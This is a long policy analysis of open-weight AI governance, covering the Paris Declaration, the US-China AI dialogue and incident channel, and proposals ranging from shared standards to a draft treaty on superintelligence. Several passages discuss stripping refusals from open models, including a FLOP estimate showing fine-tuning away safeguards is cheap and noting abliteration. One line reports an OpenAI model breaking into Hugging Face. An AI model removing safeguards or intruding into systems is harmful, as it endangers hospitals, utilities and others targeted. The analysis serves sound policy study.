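The clause has some value. Companies that publish or distribute open weights have now agreed in writing that safeguard removal is a risk worth addressing, which makes it harder for them to deny the problem to a regulator later. Closed developers such as Anthropic have agreed that open-weight development has benefits, including for safety. Negotiators could start from those two points, but it is harder to decide when the risk outweighs the benefits. In February, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, and the Paris signatories did not supply one.

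### Why the shutdown promise does not reach downloaded copies

Developers commit to building mechanisms that can halt any model operations "within their control", whether the model is in training, in use inside the company or serving customers. This is among the firmest commitments in the declaration, and it could cover nearly all of a closed model's operations.

A developer has much less control over an open-weight model. Mistral could halt a training run, pause a model that its own staff are using, close its paid service or delete the weights from Hugging Face. But a copy on a company's server in Brazil runs without any connection to Mistral, so Mistral cannot shut it down.

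The limit is reasonable in itself, but it means that the promise protects people from an open-weight model mainly before publication. A developer with doubts at that stage can still stop, but the declaration specifies no finding that would require it to.

Companies that host other developers' models for paying customers could stop many copies of those models. Microsoft does this hosting through its cloud business, and Hugging Face also offers hosted access. It is unclear whether the commitment covers hosting, because the companies control these operations but the commitment applies to them as developers of frontier models, not as hosts. A version written for hosts would fit open-weight models better, especially the largest ones.

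### Testing before and after release

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and a focus on cyber attacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to publish results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks and risk assessments. An existing network of government testing bodies would help make results comparable.

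This part could work well for open-weight models, even those from companies that did not sign. British or Japanese evaluators can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's permission and test it with its safeguards intact or removed. Other countries would learn from their results what a model already in circulation can do. However, the declaration does not define "frontier", so signatories would have to decide whether the word covers an open model that is several months behind the best closed ones.

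Publishing the results is riskier with open models, because the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. The promise covers only "non-sensitive findings", and evaluators would need to apply that limit more strictly to open models.

Testing before release depends on the developer, and the declaration's commitments on it vary in strength. All signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, and to independent third-party evaluation. A few lines later, developers promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives outsiders three days with a model before publishing its weights could argue that three days is its existing practice. The declaration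 also does not require the evaluation to take place before release, which the Call for Control had demanded in September.

The commitment to strict compliance also requires much more of signatories in France than of those in the United States, because it depends on the rules each country already has. France, Finland and the Netherlands apply the EU's AI Act, which sets standards for developers there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are based in the United States, where California requires large frontier developers to have safety frameworks but the federal government does not require particular safeguards.

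### Harm across borders and incident reports

Policy makers recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Such laws are meant both to protect those affected and to give AI companies legal certainty.

Open-weight models make it unusually difficult to assign responsibility for harm across borders. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, a hobbyist in Canada removes its refusals, a Dutch firm rents out the servers, and a criminal somewhere else uses it to shut down a Norwegian hospital. The declaration's general principle is that everyone should be accountable according to their role, which suggests dividing responsibility among all four. But it doesn't specify each party's share or provide a way to bring a claim abroad, and the developer would probably argue that it had no control over what happened after release.

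The signatories commit to information sharing and early warning on incidents, and they describe rapid alerts as essential. On the details, they say only that they see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not set up such a mechanism.

A reporting system built around developers would also miss much of the misuse of open models. Open-weight developers don't know how people use the copies they download, as WNYC notes, so reports would have to come from victims, cloud companies and platforms. This makes Hugging Face a useful signatory, since it was the victim of the July attack and is well placed to notice when a stripped version of a powerful model starts to spread. Warnings would then need to go quickly to potential targets, who can at least fix their own systems.

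The whistleblower clause may do more for open-weight safety than intended. It commits governments to offering employees confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An engineer who knows that an open-weight model failed its safety tests could use such a channel while the company can still withhold the weights. However, the channels would exist only in countries that signed, so engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou would not have them.

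### Criticism and follow-up

The day after the meeting, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc added that it has no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which all the signatories would stop or hold back a model.

The objection is sound, especially for open weights, because a limit on an open model has to work before release. But Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, might have refused to sign a text with a strict limit, and a text backed only by closed developers would have carried less weight on this subject. This is a guess about the negotiations. Neither the organisers nor the signatories appear to have answered CeSIA publicly. Macron said after the meeting that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation, on sharing alerts and on the responsibility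 of developers. The declaration's headings fit that description, but several of the clauses under them are much weaker.

Follow-up has been modest. The declaration names no secretariat and sets no date for another meeting, and as of early December the signatories do not appear to have published the common framework or opened the repository. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, a plan its foreign secretary had already announced at the Security Council. Britain and Norway, both signatories, agreed on 12 November to work more closely on AI security and international governance, as well as computing power and defence, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

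LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia had endorsed another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles for responsible development after King Charles invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. They are separate from the Paris Declaration, but were endorsed by Google and Nvidia, two large American companies that publish open-weight models and had not signed the declaration.

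## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, which did not sign the Paris Declaration, agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The two governments have authority over the developers of nearly all the leading open-weight models, so an agreement between them could do more for safeguards than any of the summit declarations. So far they have published only a few sentences about AI, none of which mentions open-weight models.

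### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), both sides called the meeting "constructive". They announced no commitments.

Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and two economic agencies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026),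 in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that this mismatch pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

In August 2024 the Chinese government indicated that a second round would follow (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). None had taken place by September 2026, when *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still gave Geneva as the last official AI dialogue.

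Analysts disagree about why the channel failed. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American delegation as technical experts who faced Chinese diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written between the Beijing and Washington summits of 2026, instead blames both governments for relying on generalists. It argues that the channel lapsed when the Biden administration left office because no institution with its own expertise and authority supported it. One failed channel is weak evidence for either explanation, and a new president might have dropped the talks regardless of who attended.

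The United States and China did reach one shared position in 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Like a 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-theft, this was a political promise and not a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

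The Lima statement is a poor model for open-weight safeguards. Each government can keep its promise by giving orders to its own nuclear forces, but neither controls the people who download a model.

### The Beijing summit and Bessent's "protocol"

Official interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. At their Beijing summit in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI.

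The two sides described this agreement differently. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Asia Society notes that Washington issued no parallel statement. Neither government appears to have published a protocol since.

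Taken literally, Bessent's aim is incompatible with publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A protocol could keep dangerous abilities in open models from non-state actors only if developers removed those abilities before release or withheld the weights. Bessent may have been thinking mainly of stolen closed models, since he made the remark so soon after Mythos.

The subject then moved into the trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, though it was the first only in the new series of talks. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each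 other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last day, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts. The passages differ in a few details.

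| | White House passage | Chinese government passage |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
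| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Open-weight models | No mention | No mention |

The two governments' texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House wrote that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. But the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text.

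The word "superintelligence" could affect which incidents the channel covers. Researchers usually reserve it for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything. The Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general, so by its definition the channel would cover an attack with an ordinary open model that is half a year behind the frontier. A future official who wanted to avoid a discussion could use the researchers' definition to argue that the channel did not cover such an attack.

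AI was a small part of the visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists it as one of eight results, along with tariff cuts and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta. Separately, the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If they do, the two countries might use that line instead of the AI incident channel to communicate about a cyber attack on a military network. Neither government has explained how the two channels would work together.

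### What the channel leaves undefined

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this privately, but neither has announced that the channel is in operation.

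Some commentators have compared the US-China AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. No published text on the AI channel requires either government to notify the other of an incident.

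The published texts also don't require either side to reply. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. An AI channel with no duty to reply could fail in the same way during the kind of crisis it is meant for.

The lack of a definition of "incident" is especially awkward for open-weight models. The term could cover the publication of a powerful model whose safeguards are easy to remove, or only an attack that used the model. Counting publication would give the other government time to prepare, but it would also turn the channel into a place for complaints about nearly every major Chinese release, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept.

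### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Bessent set out American expectations for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to an agenda relevant to open weights, but exchanging practices doesn't oblige anyone to test models.

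Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump then told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase therefore refers to no known rule and does not single out open models. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI.

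The Chinese account does not use the phrase either. In Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their overall relationship, but Xinhua does not report whether it will include AI.

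Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is considerably wider than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xi's remarks on AI, as Xinhua reported them, do not mention the military. The understanding may be what Trump meant by minimum guardrails, though neither he nor Bessent is on record as linking the two. The promise would restrain the armed forces but would not affect what a company publishes.

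It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials, and the main news agencies do not seem to have reported one. The White House might count the presidents' conversation as the "exchange" it had promised. That would meet the deadline, but it would not be the technical discussion of testing that Bessent had described. Trump's report on the trip was brief, and Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found little in it beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

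### Why the texts omit open models

The governments may have left open-weight models out of the talks deliberately. Almost all of China's leading models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Pressing for restrictions would also contradict the US government's own AI Action Plan, which encourages American developers to publish weights. Experts have proposed fuller agendas for the talks, some of which cover open models, but neither government has publicly adopted one.

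In the CNBC interview, Bessent did speak of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyber attacks. His answer was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. A lead may help defenders find weaknesses first, but it does not restore the safeguards on a model that attackers already have.

### An attack with a modified open model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a capable open-weight model. Someone removes its refusals and uploads the altered version. A criminal group in a third country then runs that version on rented servers and uses it to hack an American electricity company.

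American investigators would probably learn of the attack before anyone in China, including the developer. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That arrangement suits a closed model, like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer, because the developer can check its own records to find out what happened. With an open model, the victim's government would usually have to send the first message.

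A government using the channel would need to know what to report. If investigators seized a server with the weights still on it, they could identify the original model by comparing the file with published models. If the attackers had wiped the server, investigators might only suspect that the attack used AI.

With good evidence, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts which model the group had used, how someone had altered it and where the servers were. They could ask for help removing the altered version from Chinese websites. They could also ask what the developer knew about the model's weaknesses and whether the Chinese state was involved. China could deny involvement, offer help and warn its own power companies, which the same group might attack next.

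The denial might be the most useful part of the exchange. An attack that uses a Chinese model can easily look like a Chinese attack, even though people all over the world have the same model. Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A quick denial could give Washington a reason to check before retaliating, though it would not prove China's innocence.

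The United States could not use the channel to compel China to answer, investigate or hand over evidence, or to make the developer withdraw the model or test the next one more carefully. Even if China cooperated fully, the criminals would still have their copy, and the third country where they rented the servers is not a party to the arrangement.

Both governments would also have reasons to hold back information. To explain an attack fully, American officials might have to reveal a weakness that the electricity company had not yet repaired, or show a rival how they had traced the intruders. They might reasonably wait until the company had repaired it, but by then the warning would be less useful to China.

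The situation would be much the same if the countries were reversed. If criminals used a copy of Amazon's Ergo with its safeguards removed to attack a Chinese port, China could ask the US government to act. The US government could prosecute attackers within its reach and ask Amazon for help, but, like China, it could not recall the copies.

### Missing counterparts

A message is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. The Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that can do both for frontier AI. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who know how to test models and the officials with power over them are mostly different people.

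On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Its political standing is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations for a time, although its joint report on Kimi K3 with the British institute came out in July. Other agencies hold some of the relevant expertise. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024, and the National Security Agency knows the most about offensive cyber operations.

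Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and the Asia Society warns that his small staff will struggle to coordinate the other agencies. If the incident channel also ran through the Treasury, a warning about a fast-moving cyber attack would have to pass through an economic ministry before reaching the people who could respond.

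China has a similar problem. He Lifeng is responsible for trade and finance. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but they cannot direct the security services, the armed forces or the agencies that plan AI investment. The internet regulator has authority over developers, since it requires security assessments of those who build foundational language models. But it has traditionally focused on controlling information, and the Asia Society finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks.

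The closest Chinese equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. CAISI would therefore meet institutions that cannot speak for their government. But the two sides have some common vocabulary. A framework that a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025 covers misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, and includes a system for grading risks.

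Americans can test the best Chinese models without permission because the weights are open. Chinese researchers have no such access to the strongest American models. They say that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model, but officials in Washington tend to hear this as a request for American technology. Anthropic has already refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. If the two governments agreed to share test results, both would have examined the Chinese models, but China would have to rely largely on what it was told about the strongest American ones.

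The Asia Society expects a layered set of technical and political arrangements to take at least one or two years to emerge. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, developers will have released open models that match today's best closed ones well before then. The Asia Society also concedes that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. Better institutions would help the two governments carry out an agreement only if both already wanted one.

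### Disagreement about where the talks should lead

The Trump administration opposes turning the dialogue into global governance of AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

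Relying on prosecutors makes sense for crimes inside the United States, but it is a weaker approach to people who misuse open models from abroad. The administration's request for an incident channel suggests that it sees some need for help from other governments. Roytburg similarly observes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match.

Trump also said that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, but Chinese officials have said otherwise. Standing beside Trump on the same day, Xi spoke of a joint responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further and said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

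China gives up little by making these statements. Wang did not name a rule, and Chinese officials have not publicly offered to limit what their own companies release. The statements also help Beijing appear responsible to countries that worry about American dominance. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025, began work in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many of those countries rely on free Chinese models, so China would risk losing their support if it agreed with Washington to restrict the models.

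Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are likely to take up much of their time. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any news about the incident channel would more likely come from the two presidents' meeting than from the summit's joint statement.

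## Proposals for an agreement on releasing model weights

Researchers, former officials and think tanks have proposed several ways for the United States and China to handle the release of open-weight models. Most would place no requirements, or none yet, on a developer about to release a model. Some proposals would have the two governments only exchange knowledge, others would set common standards for dangerous models, and one group has drafted a treaty that would stop developers from training such models at all. The two governments have endorsed only general principles. In July 2026 the members of APEC, an Asia-Pacific economic forum that includes both countries, backed open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

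### Exchange without conditions

The least demanding approach would create no international duty for developers. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own models because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and experts would meet to discuss emerging threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. Some of the shared methods would also make a rival's models slightly more capable. Sheehan accepts this within limits, arguing that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

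Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other. If a Chinese official says that laboratories are testing for a certain risk, the Americans need not believe it, but a detailed conversation often shows whether anyone has thought seriously about the problem. Sheehan thinks half-hearted safety work would fail, and so would walk away from talks if China wanted only to trade safety measures for looser export controls on chips.

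MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same framework to open models. They propose that the US and China discuss how to make these models more secure, because nobody yet knows how to keep safeguards in place once anyone can modify the weights. They would not use the talks to press China to publish less, and they reject any deal that would give China better chips in return for limits on its open models. The two sides might discuss restrictions on release after they had built some trust. Until then, Moonshot's engineers might learn from American researchers how to make refusals harder to remove, but Moonshot would be free to ignore the advice.

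Parallel action relies on national self-interest, which gives countries less reason to safeguard open models than closed ones. The country whose company publishes a model gains customers and influence, while the victims of misuse may be anywhere. Restraint by one country also achieves less, because people who can't get a dangerous ability from an American model can download a Chinese one. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

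*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, supports voluntary norms and crisis channels. It urges negotiators to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs", partly because a competitor might not reciprocate. That fear is reasonable, but the United States would use verifiable metrics to find out whether China had reciprocated.

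### Shared standards and red lines

In The Wire China, Loke and Casper propose a working group of policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to compare concerns and good practice. If that went well, the group would give developers shared standards to comply with for high-risk open-weight models. Later the two countries might agree on red lines, meaning levels of capability or risk that no frontier model, open or closed, may exceed.

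Loke and Casper think this is realistic because both governments already do some of the work. Last year China's internet regulator urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank linked to the government tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI tests Chinese models. Both countries also want open models to thrive, and a disaster involving one open model could turn the public against all of them.

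Loke and Casper argue that outsiders can inspect published weights without trusting anyone. Such inspection is more useful once testers have a standard to measure against, but it has limits and starts only after publication. Loke and Casper also leave the hardest choices to the working group, including which models count as high-risk and whether a developer whose model fails must withhold it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, addresses a related question in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which recommends that the US and Chinese governments start by establishing a way to define urgent safety concerns.

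A September 2026 proposal by Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has much in common with Loke and Casper's plan. Xiao also recommends a joint technical working group and thinks the countries could converge on testing before deployment and on "responsible release practices", but does not define those practices or propose a separate rule for open weights. Even so, a Chinese expert was willing to discuss release, the subject on which MacCarthy and Schonander expected Beijing to resist pressure. Xiao thinks the talks would go better if neither government imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just beforehand, and criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

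MacCarthy and Schonander, two American analysts, want the governments to discuss limits sooner. They quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who suggests red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Most of these concern what people do with AI, so a developer could publish a powerful model without crossing them. The exception is the red line on use by non-state actors, because anyone can download an open model.

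The other analyst, Chris McGuire, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development, probably in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", as MacCarthy and Schonander quote him. But in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls" to change China's calculations. Tighter controls could, however, make Beijing less willing to limit open-weight releases. Loke and Casper note that Chinese policymakers value open-weight AI partly because it weakens the effect of American chip controls.

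Kimmel, a former US diplomat, tried to find out which topics such talks could handle. Seven former American officials with experience of government talks with China, and six participants in unofficial dialogues, rated twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software (ordinary programs, not AI models). The participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

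When Kimmel combined the ratings for feasibility and value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. The ratings are inconclusive because they came from thirteen people, most from Kimmel's own network, but they suggest that a release standard would have a better chance if it began with weapons of mass destruction rather than with cyber attacks or AI in general.

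### A certificate before hosting

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), published on the same day as MacCarthy and Schonander's advice, proposes a much stricter system. A neutral technical body would set standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including Chinese open ones, against these standards before deployment. The United States would require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

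The United States could start this without China's consent, because the legal duty would fall on hosts under US jurisdiction. Chinese developers would still need a certificate to reach users through those hosts. The Chinese government might well see this as the kind of pressure that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep out of the talks, although the same tests would apply to American models.

Like any control on hosting, certification would do little about smaller models, which a developer could publish on a Chinese site for anyone to download. MacCarthy's main argument for certification is that the likely alternative, a US ban on Chinese models, would be worse because Airbnb, DoorDash and many start-ups use them. The United States has not imposed such a ban so far. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it was relying on procurement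 bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

MacCarthy also wrote in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any such requirement does not yet cover the country's leading open models.

### Whether the United States needs open models of its own

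Hedlin argues that the United States should build up its own open-weight industry before it asks China to accept limits, because otherwise the request will look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. Hedlin wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. Hedlin also proposes that the federal agencies that benefit most from running their own models favour American open ones, and that closed laboratories consider selling open developers the right to train on the outputs of closed models.

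Cold War history gives the argument some support. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate over similar missiles the Soviet Union already had. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy that whole class of weapon. Each had something to give up, as Hedlin wants for open models. But they could destroy the missiles after reaching a deal. If the United States published frontier models to strengthen its negotiating position, copies would remain in circulation even if the talks succeeded.

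Amazon's release of Ergo has partly met Hedlin's condition, but it is too early to see any effect on diplomacy. Even if both countries had comparable models, the same rule would hurt China more than the United States. Most leading Chinese laboratories depend on open release, while most of their American rivals keep their best models closed and would lose little. China could reasonably ask for limits on closed models in return, which would be closer to McGuire's mutual constraints.

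Federal funding could also create a new obstacle, because companies that depended on it would have good reason to lobby against limits on release. The safety criteria are the most promising part of the plan. If the government refused to fund models whose safeguards are easy to remove, American developers would have a reason to make safeguards harder to remove before any agreement existed.

People can want American open models without wanting an agreement with China. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), published in October by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. The term usually means legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. If those conditions included safety tests, the same law could later serve as the American half of a joint standard with China.

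### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, perhaps for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, each with a veto.

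The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, developers must submit their code and data for review, use only approved methods and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers need no permission.
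- **For models that already exist**, nobody may carry out further training above 10²³ FLOP.

To enforce these limits, the parties would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Within 120 days, they would register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move any cluster outside a declared facility into one. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unregistered clusters would be of little use for a banned training run.

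The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no article on publishing weights. A developer with permission to train a model could apparently release it, though inspectors could refuse permission or demand changes beforehand. Another article forbids publishing banned research, which could cover new training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

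Removing safeguards is a small modification. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose someone retrained all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on ten million tokens, which should be ample for undoing its refusals:

6 × (2.8 × 10¹²) × 10⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about one-sixtieth of the level at which the draft requires developers even to report a training run. Abliteration would not count towards the limit, because it involves no retraining.

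The treaty would reduce the danger from open models mainly by preventing developers from training more capable ones. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. But the treaty would require a very large sacrifice from a government that worries mainly about hackers. The draft also restricts AI research and allows military attacks on data centres as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

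Their appendices contain two smaller ideas that would fit a more ordinary agreement. The United States would work with China on standards for open-weight models and for evaluations, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The two countries would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. If publishing weights counted as deployment, China would have to warn the United States before a company such as Moonshot released a powerful model. A month's notice would give hospitals and electricity companies time to prepare, though it wouldn't make the model safer.

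The table applies the proposals to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Proposal | What Moonshot would have had to do first | Likely effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel action (Sheehan; MacCarthy and Schonander) | Follow Chinese law | None |
| Shared standards (Loke and Casper) | Meet the standard, if the model counted as high-risk | Unknown until someone writes the standard |
| Certification (MacCarthy) | Pass an audit in order to use American hosts | Possible delay in the US; none on Chinese sites |
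| Payments to US developers (Hedlin) | Nothing | None directly |
| Prior notice (appendix by Scher and colleagues) | Tell its government, which would tell Washington | Same model, perhaps a later date |
| Full treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Obtain permission to train | Almost certainly no model to release |

### Diffusion and concentration of power

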